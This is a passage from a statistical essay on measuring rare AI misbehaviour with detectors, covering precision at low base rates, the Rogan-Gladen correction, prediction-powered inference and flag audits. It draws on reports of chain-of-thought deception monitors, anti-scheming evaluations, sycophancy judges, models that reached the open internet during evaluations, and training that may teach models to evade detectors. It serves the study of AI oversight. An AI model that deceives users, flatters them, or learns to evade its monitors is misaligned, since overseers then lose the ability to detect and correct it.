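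Overall, GPT-5.4 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking and slightly easier than GPT-5.2 Thinking. On the Anti-Scheming evaluation, recall and the true-negative rate were lower than for GPT-5 Thinking. On the Memory evaluation, which tests whether the monitor detects that a remembered hint has influenced the model, the true-negative rate fell sharply.

OpenAI staff then read samples of the errors. On Anti-Scheming, the monitor was meant to flag anything suspicious, while the grader counted only one kind of failure. Many of the false positives were replies that the monitor flagged as broadly suspicious for some other reason, though in a few cases the monitor was wrong. The mismatch also affected the misses. For example, if a model attempted something improper and then admitted it, the grader still counted it as misconduct but the monitor did not flag it. The recall figure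 is also based on relatively few positive cases.

On Memory, the model's reasoning often mentioned the hint and seemed to use it, so the monitor flagged the output. The grader checked only the final answer, found no effect, and labelled the output clean. The flag is wrong if "influenced by the hint" refers to the answer, but if it refers to the reasoning, these outputs are hidden positives of the kind described above. OpenAI adds that the model may sometimes overstate its use of the hint, in which case the flags would be false.

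The company concludes that much of the fall may come from the evaluations rather than the model. It will leave both evaluations out of future system cards until it fixes the mismatch in Anti-Scheming and improves the grading in Memory.

This explanation is credible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The card doesn't report how many of the errors fell into each category. The staff also read cases where the monitor and grader disagreed, but a review limited to those cases would miss any errors the two share. If the earlier model was tested with the same monitor and grader, a mismatch alone doesn't explain why the rates got worse, and something about the new model's outputs must have made the mismatch matter more. Length is one possibility, since GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning was much shorter than GPT-5 Thinking's on these same two evaluations. Dropping the evaluations avoids publishing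 a misleading number, but readers of later cards won't see whether the problem persists.

### When to measure again

A new version of the monitored model is therefore reason enough to measure the rate again, and so is any change to the detector, including a reworded prompt. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses LLM judges to find violations of human rights principles, a judge model called Fanar missed about 14 violations for every compliant response it wrongly flagged. The ratio was about 20 to 1 with a second version of the prompt, and about 5 to 1 with a few worked examples in the prompt. Another judge made more false flags than misses with every prompt, so a team that switches judges can't reuse its old estimate of the false-positive rate.

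Unannounced changes are harder to notice. A supplier may update the model behind a judge, or users may start asking for different things. To tell these apart, the operator can regularly rerun the detector on a stored set of clean outputs and label a small random sample of recent traffic. A change in the flag rate on the stored set points to the detector, while the false-positive rate on recent traffic also reflects changes in the outputs.

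The samples must be large enough to show a change worth acting on. Suppose the false-positive rate has been 1%, and the operator labels enough traffic each month to get 1,000 new clean outputs. An alarm that goes off when 17 or more of those outputs are flagged would catch a doubling of the rate about 78% of the time in any one month. If the rate had not changed, the alarm would go off by chance in about 3% of months, or roughly once in three years.

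## What one flag means when the behaviour is rare

Suppose a deception detector has a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it checks a million conversations. If the model deceives the user in 0.1% of them, 1,000 conversations are deceptive and 999,000 are clean. The detector flags 840 of the deceptive conversations and 9,990 of the clean ones, so a flagged conversation has about an 8% chance (840 out of 10,830) of being deceptive.

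### Bayes' rule for flags

Dividing these counts by a million gives the general formula. Correct flags make up a share *pR* of all conversations and false flags a share (1 − *p*)*F*, so

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

This is Bayes' rule applied to flags, and it is often easier to use with odds. Before the detector runs, the odds that a conversation is deceptive are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by *R*/*F*, which is 84 here, giving 84 to 999, or about 1 to 12.

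With recall fixed at 84%, precision varies with the base rate and the false-positive rate as follows:

| Base rate | *F* = 5% | *F* = 1% | *F* = 0.1% | *F* = 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 65% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 46% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 7.8% | 46% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 7.7% | 46% |

The 46% figure appears three times because, when the behaviour is rare, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of the base rate to the false-positive rate. If a developer makes a behaviour ten times rarer, the detector's false-positive rate must also fall tenfold to keep the same precision. Recall matters much less. In the opening example, a detector that caught every deceptive conversation would still have a precision of only 9%.

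The 8% precision is also uncertain. If the false-positive rate of 1% comes from 10 flags among 1,000 clean outputs, its 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, so precision could be anywhere from 14% down to 4.5%. Operators usually know the base rate even less well. A base rate between 0.03% and 0.3% would put precision between 2.5% and 20%. All the rates also have to refer to the same unit of decision, because a false-positive rate per turn understates the rate per conversation.

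### The false-positive rate that a given precision requires

An operator who wants a precision of *P* can solve the formula for the false-positive rate:

*F* = *pR*(1 − *P*) / ((1 − *p*)*P*).

For half of the flags in the example to be correct, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.084%, a twelfth of what it was. For nine in ten to be correct, it must fall to about 0.0093%, or one false flag per 10,700 clean conversations. As a rough guide, at least half of the flags are correct when the false-positive rate is no higher than the base rate times recall.

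To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.084%, a tester would need about 3,560 clean conversations with no flags. Showing that it is below 0.0093% would take about 32,000.

### Precision on a balanced benchmark

Many benchmarks contain about as many positives as clean outputs. On a benchmark with 500 of each, the detector in the example would flag 420 deceptive conversations and 5 clean ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. Its recall and false-positive rate have not changed, but the benchmark has one clean conversation for every deceptive one, while the traffic has 999.

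The US National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), gives a similar comparison for a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the guilty people tested. If half of the people tested are guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, 81% of those who fail the test are guilty. If the same test screens a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is guilty, 0.4% of those who fail are guilty. The council derived these figures from an idealised ROC curve and warned against taking them literally, but expected any credible curve to give results of the same order of magnitude.

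A reader can often convert a published precision to another base rate even if the paper leaves out the false-positive rate. The *PersistBench* sycophancy judge made 25 correct flags and 5 false ones, so the odds that a flag was correct were 5 to 1. Its test set had 31 sycophantic responses and 19 acceptable ones, odds of about 1.6 to 1. Dividing the flag odds by the test-set odds gives *R*/*F*, about 3.1. If 1% of ordinary responses are sycophantic, a flag from this judge raises the odds from 1 in 99 to 3.1 in 99, so about 3% of its flags would be correct. That estimate is rough, but even if the false-positive rate were 9%, the lowest value consistent with the count, precision would be only about 8%, compared with the published 83%.

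### Intrusion alarms and lie detectors

This problem is old in computer security, where intrusion detection systems raise an alarm when a computer's logs suggest a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site with a few dozen machines that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins. He assumed that each break-in affects ten records, so he treated the log as 100,000 events of ten records each, two of which were break-ins.

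If the system wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, the site gets about one false alarm a day. About 66% of alarms are real if the system catches every break-in, and 58% if it catches 70% of break-ins. If it catches 70% but the false-alarm rate is ten times higher, only 12% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognise intrusions.

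He also showed why a cap on false alarms is not enough. A site that can tolerate 100 false alarms a day could accept a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. But with at most two real break-ins a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and he expected that staff would have stopped paying attention. His evidence was indirect. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, but nobody had run such experiments with security staff.

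Axelsson then compared his requirement with published test results. Several systems raised false alarms at ten to a thousand times the rate he thought tolerable. At those rates, between about one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real. Three other systems came close to the requirement, though he doubted that their results would hold on real networks. He suspected that one of the evaluations used new attacks in its final test but the same kind of background traffic as in training, so it may have barely tested whether the systems could ignore unfamiliar harmless activity.

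The requirement of one in 100,000 depends on assumptions that Axelsson called subjective, including the number of break-ins and the choice of ten records as the unit, so someone who monitors a language model should not copy it. At a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 70%, a false-positive rate of 0.05%, fifty times as high as Axelsson's, would give the same 58% precision.

Many papers that introduce software to screen people for deception compare systems by how well they tell liars from truth-tellers, and leave out the base rate and the consequences of errors. Twitchell and Fuller (2019) similarly argue in *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems* that this overstates how accurate and useful the systems are where deception is rare.

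The National Research Council worked through an example in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a polygraph test. It assumed an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than it thought polygraphs achieve. With a threshold that catches eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only 0.5% of those who fail are spies. A much stricter threshold reduces the number of loyal employees who fail to 39, but it catches only two spies and misses the other eight. Even then, only 5% of those who fail are spies.

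At the strict threshold, passing the test is weak evidence that someone is not a spy. Of the 9,959 people who pass, eight are spies, or 0.08%, compared with 0.10% of the whole workforce. Yet the council believed that officials in several agencies widely regarded anyone who passed as cleared. An operator who raises a detector's threshold to flag fewer clean outputs should not treat an unflagged conversation as cleared.

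### Using weak flags to decide what to read

A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the opening example, a flag raises the probability of deception from 0.1% to 8%, nearly eighty times as high. Reviewers who read all 10,830 flagged conversations would find 840 deceptive ones, compared with about 11 if they read the same number chosen at random. At five minutes per conversation, finding each deceptive one takes a little over an hour of reading with the detector and about 83 hours without it.

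The detector can still save too little time to help. With a base rate of 0.01% and the same detector, finding each case takes about ten hours. An operator who can't spend that long may have to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

The 8% is also an average over all flags, and those with higher scores are more likely to be correct. The invented sycophancy detector from the first section flags responses that score above 70. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 10% of the responses it scores above 90 are sycophantic, compared with 1.3% of those it scores between 70 and 90. Reviewers who start with the highest scores find most of the cases early and can stop when too few flags turn out to be correct.

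Axelsson's worry about inattentive staff applies here too, since a reviewer who has dismissed twelve flags in a row may skim the thirteenth. The operator can measure this by mixing known deceptive conversations into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch two-thirds, the detector and reviewers together have a recall of 56%, compared with 84% for the detector alone.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes two extremes that an operator has to avoid. Acting on every alarm wastes effort because so many are false, and ignoring alarms makes the system pointless. The paper analyses "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. People who monitor AI models usually take a middle course and check flagged outputs again before acting on them.

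### A second check

Doctors often use a cheap test first and then a more accurate, more expensive or more invasive one for people who test positive, such as a mammogram followed by a biopsy. They usually set the threshold of the first test to catch most real cases, so most positives are false when the disease is rare, and they use the second test to rule those out.

Suppose the 10,830 flagged conversations go to a second check that confirms 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the clean ones. It confirms 756 of the 840 deceptive conversations and about 200 of the 9,990 clean ones, which raises precision from 8% to 79%. Recall falls from 84% to 76%, because both checks now have to flag a deceptive conversation. The second check has much higher precision than it would on raw traffic, since about one in 13 of the conversations it receives is deceptive instead of one in 1,000.

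This calculation assumes that when the first detector wrongly flags a clean conversation, the second is no more likely to flag it than any other clean conversation. This is usually too optimistic for two LLM judges that read the same transcript, because both tend to flag clean conversations that closely resemble the behaviour.

Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Multiplying the rates suggests that both would flag only 0.01% of clean conversations, or about 100 out of 999,000. Now suppose that 2% of the clean conversations are near misses, such as role play. Each detector flags 40% of those and about 0.2% of the rest, which still comes to 1% overall. Even if the detectors' errors are independent within each group, both will flag 16% of the near misses, or about 3,200 conversations:

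| | Multiplying the overall rates | With shared near misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deceptive conversations that both flag | 706 | 706 |
| Clean conversations that both flag | 100 | 3,200 |
| Precision | 88% | 18% |

The second detector has a false-positive rate of 1% across all clean conversations but 32% on those that the first detector wrongly flagged. Only the 32% matters for a second check, and a tester can measure it by running the second detector on a labelled sample of the first one's false flags. If the detectors also agreed on true cases, so that the second caught every true case the first had caught, recall would stay at 84% instead of falling to 71%, although precision would rise only to 21%.

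A second check is more likely to make different errors if it uses different evidence. For example, when an agent reports that it has sent a file, a program can check the mail log, which isn't affected by how the report is worded. If another judge or a person does the second check by reading the same transcript, they should at least not see the first verdict. The National Research Council makes this point about polygraph examiners, who would agree more if they saw one another's results but would probably be less accurate as a group.

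In 2026, after a misconfiguration had let its models reach the open internet during four cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic used a two-stage search to look for similar incidents in the records of internal runs. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts of roughly 481 million, a total reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

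The first stage left about 2% of the transcripts to read. It would be wrong to count the rest of the 9.2 million as false positives for misconduct, because the first stage looked only for traces of internet access, which many harmless runs may contain.

The result is reassuring about other incidents only if the search has high recall, and four known cases are a weak test of that. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble an undiscovered incident. Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, which may have made it more likely to miss incidents. In Kasneci and Kasneci's study, GPT-5.2 missed every sycophantic reply by its own tutor. A second reviewer from another developer would make the negative result more convincing.

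### Acting on flags

If a flag only sends a conversation to a reviewer, a false flag wastes five minutes of the reviewer's time. Acting on flags without review, at a precision of 8%, means about twelve mistaken actions for every correct one, so it makes sense only if a correct action does more than about twelve times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

Blocking replies could meet that condition for some very harmful behaviours, but probably not for ordinary flattery. To stop 840 sycophantic replies, the operator would also block 9,990 acceptable ones.

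An accusation needs much stronger evidence than one flag. At 8% precision, a researcher who picks one flagged transcript to show that a model deceives its users has probably picked a false positive. For the same reason, the National Research Council advised agencies that insisted on screening employees by polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for a personnel decision. It cited a review of FBI security, which reported that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases and that the officers concerned were in effect suspended, some for years.

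Training on flags can also do widespread harm. If a developer penalised a model for every flagged conversation in the example, 92% of the penalties would be for clean conversations, many of them near misses. The model might learn to avoid role play, or to stop agreeing with users who are right. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that such penalties did little harm, but that is weak evidence here because half of the answers in their data were lies.

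Correct flags can also cause trouble in training, because a model that loses reward when flagged may learn to evade the detector. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company modified a classifier to avoid this incentive before using it in some of its training environments. Evasion would be hard to notice from the number of flags. If recall in the example fell from 84% to 20%, precision would drop from 8% to 2%, but the flag rate would only fall from 1.08% to 1.02%, because nearly all the flags were already false.

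## Turning a share of flagged outputs into an estimate of the behaviour

The share of outputs a detector flags can differ from the share that show the behaviour, because the flagged share includes false flags and leaves out misses. Suppose a sycophancy detector flags 600 of 10,000 outputs, or 6%. In separate tests, it flagged 20 of 500 clean outputs and 80 of 100 outputs known to be sycophantic, so its false-positive rate is about 4% and its recall about 80%.

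### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The flag rate *q* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F* can also be written as *q* = *F* + *p*(*R* − *F*). The detector flags a share *F* of outputs even if the behaviour never occurs, and each percentage point of real behaviour adds *R* − *F* of a point, here 0.76. Solving for the base rate gives

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (6% − 4%) / (80% − 4%), or 2.6%, which is less than half the flag rate.

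When the behaviour is rare, the flag rate is close to *F* and gives little information about how rare it is. This detector would flag 4.00% of outputs if none were sycophantic and 4.08% if one in 1,000 were. In a sample of 10,000, chance alone can move the flag rate by about 0.4 percentage points either way. An operator who saw a flag rate of 4.0% could conclude only that the base rate is below about 0.5%, even if they knew *F* exactly.

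The flag rate can also understate how common the behaviour is. This happens when *p* is above *F* / (*F* + 1 − *R*), which is 17% for this detector, because misses then outnumber false flags.

### The three sources of error

All three rates in the formula come from samples. If the samples are independent, with *n* scored outputs, *n*₀ clean outputs and *n*₁ known positives, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

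[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *F*(1 − *F*)/*n*₀ + *p*² *R*(1 − *R*)/*n*₁] / (*R* − *F*)².

| Sample | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 scored outputs | 0.0000056 | 7% |
| 500 clean outputs | 0.0000728 | 92% |
| 100 known positives | 0.0000011 | 1% |

The square root of the variance is 1.17 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of ±2.3 points, so the plain 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 4.9%. Most of the variance comes from the clean set, because the false-positive rate applies to the 97% of outputs that are clean, while recall applies only to the 2.6% that are sycophantic. Labelling 1,500 more clean outputs would narrow the margin to ±1.3 points. Adding 1,500 known positives instead, or scoring 100,000 outputs rather than 10,000, would leave it at ±2.2 points or more.

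The lower limit of 0.3% is weak evidence that any sycophancy occurred. If none occurred, the true false-positive rate must be about 6%, and a detector with that rate would flag 20 or fewer of 500 clean outputs about 3% of the time.

### An adjusted interval and how to divide the labels

The plain interval is unreliable when samples are small or rates are close to 0 or 1. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an adjusted interval from earlier work on disease testing. For 95% confidence, it starts by adding a few imaginary outputs to each sample:

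- *q* becomes (flags + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84)
- *F* becomes (false flags + 1) / (*n*₀ + 2)
- *R* becomes (correct flags + 1) / (*n*₁ + 2)

The correction and the variance formula then use these rates and the enlarged sample sizes. A small extra term shifts the centre of the interval, and any part below 0 or above 1 is cut off. In the example, the three rates become 6.02%, 4.18% and 79.4%, and the interval runs from 0.04% to 4.8%. The best single estimate is still 2.6%.

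Lee and colleagues estimate the share of responses that are correct, so correct responses are their positive class. For a detector that flags incorrect responses, their "sensitivity" is therefore 1 − *F* and their "specificity" is *R*. Swapping the classes turns an estimate of *p* into an estimate of 1 − *p* and changes nothing else.

The main simulation used a judge with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The judge scored 1,000 outputs, and its error rates were estimated from 200 labelled outputs, 100 from each class. The simulation was repeated 10,000 times at each of 21 base rates from 0 to 100%. Intervals based on the raw share of flagged outputs almost never contained the true base rate, except near the point where false positives and false negatives cancel out. The adjusted intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every base rate.

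Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the classes. It says to label about

((1 − *q*)/*q*) × √(*F* / (1 − *R*))

clean outputs for every known positive. The example gives a ratio of 7, so 600 labels should be split into about 525 clean outputs and 75 positives. That split has a margin of just under ±2.3 points, compared with ±2.9 for an equal split. The rule assumes a detector accurate enough for *q* to stand in for *p*. Minimising the variance formula directly would call for 18 clean outputs per positive, but the margin would only fall to ±2.2 points and recall would depend on about 30 cases.

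The operator doesn't know *F* and *R* before labelling, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of, say, ten outputs of each class, again adding one imaginary flag and one imaginary non-flag to each class. With ten clean outputs, the lowest possible estimate of the false-positive rate is 1 in 12, or 8%, so a pilot for a good detector should include more clean outputs.

### The test on Chatbot Arena

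For a test on real data, Lee and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and estimated how often each of six models won, counting a win for that model as the positive class. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the other 90% as the test set. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

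With so much uncertainty, the correction can make a ranking worse. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, its raw verdicts ranked the six models correctly in 86% of splits, and the corrected estimates did so in only 46%. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, the corrected estimates did better, at 75% against 61% for the raw verdicts. The raw verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more distorted, and correcting them helped even with 10% of the votes used for calibration. The share of correct rankings rose from 0% to 37% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 7% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

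Lee and colleagues also compared the corrected estimate with a direct estimate of the win rate from the human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they checked was accurate enough to give the corrected estimate a lower variance than the direct one, even with unlimited judged pairs. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

In the same comparison, the sycophancy detector does worse than hand labelling. If people labelled 600 outputs drawn at random from the traffic, they would find about 16 sycophantic ones, and the Wilson interval would run from 1.6% to 4.3%. That is narrower than the interval from 600 calibration labels and 10,000 detector scores. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, a detector with these error rates improves on hand labelling only when the base rate is between about 10% and 69%.

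### Which shifts the correction survives

The correction remains valid if the base rate changes, provided that *F* and *R* stay the same. An operator can therefore measure them on 500 clean outputs and 100 positives even if the traffic has a very different mix. Lee and colleagues checked this by simulating a test set with a base rate of 50% and calibration sets with base rates from 25% to 75%. Of the estimates they tried, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

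The estimate is wrong if *F* or *R* has changed, and both can change with the outputs even if the detector stays the same. An error in *F* matters most when the behaviour is rare. If the false-positive rate in the traffic is 5% instead of 4%, the base rate is 1.3% instead of 2.6%, and if it is 6%, there is no sycophancy. An error in recall has less effect. If recall is 60% instead of 80%, the base rate is 3.6% instead of 2.6%.

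When *F* and *R* differ between strata, such as short and long replies, the operator can correct the flagged share in each stratum separately and then take the weighted average. This requires labelled outputs from every stratum.

Comparing two models with one set of error rates is especially risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw verdicts from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates increased the error considerably, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better on Qwen's. With separate error rates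 for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

On the maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers did not differ clearly between them. Yet correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma behind by 9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. An operator comparing a new model with an old one therefore needs labelled outputs from both, and even then should distrust small differences.

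### Negative estimates and weak detectors

The corrected estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the measured false-positive rate. If the detector in the example flagged 3% of outputs, the formula would give −1.3%. A negative estimate can occur by chance when the behaviour is rare. One that is below zero by much more than its margin of error means the clean set has a higher false-positive rate than the traffic, perhaps because it includes too many near misses.

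Lee and colleagues' code replaces negative estimates with zero, which is reasonable for a single result but biases an average. Suppose the behaviour never occurs and the operator measures it every month with a new clean set of 500. About half of the estimates will be negative. Replacing them with zero would produce a long-run average of about 0.5%, even though the true rate is zero. Anyone who plans to average or compare estimates should keep the negative values.

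The correction also becomes unreliable when *R* is close to *F*. It divides by the difference *R* − *F*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*, so an error in the flag rate or the false-positive rate has a larger effect on the estimate as *J* shrinks. If the detector had caught only 14 of the 100 known positives, the corrected estimate would be 2% / 10%, or 20%, with a margin of ±20 points. If *R* equals *F*, the flag rate is the same whatever the base rate, so it can't be used to estimate the base rate.

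This happens with current judges. In Fiedler's biology test, *J* for Mistral Large on Gemma's answers was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so even the sign of the correction is uncertain. It is sensible to calculate an interval for *R* − *F* before making any correction and, if it comes near zero, to leave the flag rate uncorrected and label it as such.

### Prediction-powered inference

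Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flag rate without estimating *F* or *R*. People label a random sample of the traffic, and the operator calculates how far the sample's flag rate exceeds its true rate of the behaviour. Subtracting that difference from the flag rate for all outputs gives the estimate:

*p* = *q* − (false flags − misses) / (labelled outputs).

Suppose a detector flags 6% of all outputs. People label a random sample of 600 and find 18 sycophantic outputs, of which the detector missed 4, and 582 clean ones, of which it flagged 26. The detector therefore flagged 22 more outputs in the sample than were sycophantic, so the prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is 6% − 22/600, or 2.3%. The labels alone would give 18/600, or 3.0%. The PPI estimate is lower because the detector flagged 6.7% of the sample but only 6% of all outputs, which suggests that the sample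 happened to contain too many sycophantic outputs.

With a weak detector, that adjustment is too large. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies it by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

*p* = (share of positives in the sample) + λ × (*q* − flag rate in the sample).

Plain PPI corresponds to λ = 1. In the example, the best λ is about 0.33, which gives 2.8%. As *R* − *F* approaches zero, so does the best λ, and the method uses only the labels, a safeguard that the Rogan-Gladen correction lacks.

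Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that PPI++ has a lower variance still. On three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the votes as labels, the 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. Intervals based on raw verdicts were much narrower, but for several combinations of judge and models they never contained the true win rate.

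The judges may not have narrowed the PPI++ intervals at all. The labelled samples contained only about 41 to 49 votes, and the standard formula gives intervals 23 to 26 points wide from that many votes alone. The judges were also weak, with *R* − *F* between 0.14 and 0.46.

PPI requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the traffic. If an operator applies it to the original 500 clean outputs and 100 positives, the 20 false flags and 20 misses cancel, and the estimate stays at 6%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because they expect labelled sets to have different base rates from the traffic. Chen and colleagues assume the same base rate and leave changes in it to future work. An operator who can label a random sample should use PPI++. For deception, a random sample may contain hardly any positives, so the operator may have to collect them separately and use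 Rogan-Gladen.

### Auditing the flags

An operator can also have people read the flagged outputs, then multiply the flag rate by the share of flags that are correct. If they read all 600 flags in the example, they should find about 210 correct, a precision of 35%, which gives an estimate of 6% × 35% = 2.1%. This method removes the false flags and doesn't require a clean set. But the estimate is of *pR* rather than *p*, because it leaves out the roughly 50 sycophantic outputs the detector missed.

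In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) used this method to measure whether further training had stopped two models, QwQ and a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of R1, from affirming users' false beliefs. They sampled three answers to each question, and a text matcher flagged the question if any answer asserted the false claim. Claude then audited the flags and counted a case as deceptive only if the answer adopted the false claim and the same model didn't assert that claim when asked neutrally.

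| Version | Flag rate, R1 | After audit, R1 | Flag rate, QwQ | After audit, QwQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 65.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 66.6% |
| After the older method, NPO | 41.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 2.5% |
| After Tang and Khanna's method | 6.7% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

Each version of a model needs its own audit, because the precision of the flags can differ widely between versions. More than 90% of the flags on the original QwQ were correct, but only about 12% were after NPO, because most of the answers flagged after NPO kept a flattering tone without asserting the false claim. Applying the original model's precision to the NPO version would have given a deception rate of about 19% instead of 2.5%.

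Tang and Khanna report final rates of 2.5% (3 deceptive cases out of 120; Wilson interval 0.9% to 7.1%) and 1.0% (3 out of 286; 0.4% to 3.0%). The intervals account for the small number of questions but not for mistakes by Claude, whose verdicts Tang and Khanna did not compare with human labels.

The intervals also don't account for unflagged deception. When Claude read 60 unflagged cases from the original models, it found 25 to be deceptive. If that share held for all unflagged cases, the original rates would rise from 50% to about 65% for R1 and from 67% to about 78% for QwQ. Tang and Khanna call their original rates lower bounds. For a closely related training method, Claude found no deception in 50 unflagged cases, but by the rule of three, up to 6% could still have been deceptive, which is higher than either final rate. The evidence for a large reduction in deception is still convincing,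 but it doesn't establish the exact remaining rate.

There are two ways to account for unflagged cases. One is to divide by recall, which in the example gives 2.1% / 80%, or 2.6%. The other is to label a random sample of the unflagged outputs as well. If 3 of 600 were sycophantic, that would add about 0.5 points, giving 2.6% with an interval of about 2.2% to 3.5% for these 10,000 outputs. The second method takes more labelling but doesn't depend on a recall figure from elsewhere.

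For the sycophancy detector, with a base rate of 2.6%, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Outputs labelled | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen | 500 clean, 100 positive | ±2.3 |
| PPI | 600 at random | ±1.7 |
| Labels alone | 600 at random | ±1.3 |
| PPI++ | 600 at random | ±1.1 |
| Flag audit divided by recall | 600 flags, 100 positive | ±0.4 |

Auditing does best here because about a third of the flagged outputs are sycophantic, compared with one in 38 of a random sample. But its margin assumes that recall is the same in real traffic as on the known positives. If the known positives were unusually blatant and the detector catches only half of the real cases, the base rate is 4.2%, far outside the margin.

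## How results mislead when the false-positive rate is missing

Correcting a flag rate requires the detector's false-positive rate, which published results sometimes omit. Readers can often work out that rate, or at least an upper limit on it, from the other reported figures. In two published cases, doing so changes how the headline result should be read.

### A fall in flagged deception from 4.8% to 2.1%

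Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI ran a chain-of-thought monitor on conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an older reasoning model, and about 2.1% from its successor, gpt-5-thinking. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI also tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

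The card describes the 4.8% and 2.1% as percentages of responses flagged. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), describes them as "rates of deception" and mentions neither precision nor recall. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported them as a drop in the "deception rate".

OpenAI did not publish the monitor's false-positive rate with these figures, or the share of the internal set that was deceptive. If half of the set was deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% imply a false-positive rate of 84% × 19/81, or about 20%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged about a fifth of ordinary responses, but it flagged only 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking, so its false-positive rate on those responses was at most 2.1%.

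There are two ways to reconcile the figures. The internal set may have been mostly clean, since a false-positive rate of 2.1% gives a precision of 81% only if no more than about 10% of the conversations are deceptive. Or its clean conversations may have been much harder to classify than ordinary ones, in which case the 81% is a poor guide to precision in real traffic.

If recall was 84% for both models and the false-positive rate was also the same for both, the correction formula gives these true rates of deception:

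| False-positive rate | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 2.3-fold | 3.2 points |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 3.5-fold | 3.3 points |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.12% | 28-fold | 3.3 points |

These calculations use the published figures and are not OpenAI's own claims. They show that deception may have fallen by a little over half or almost disappeared, depending on a false-positive rate that nobody outside the company knows. In the first row, both true rates are higher than the flag rates because the monitor misses some deception and no false flags offset the misses.

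The proportional reduction depends only on the false-positive rate, because recall cancels out of the ratio (4.8% − *F*) / (2.1% − *F*). The difference in percentage points is 2.7 / (*R* − *F*), which depends mostly on recall. If the monitor caught only 42% of real cases, half the measured figure, the difference at a false-positive rate of 1% would double to 6.6 points, but the reduction would still be 3.5-fold.

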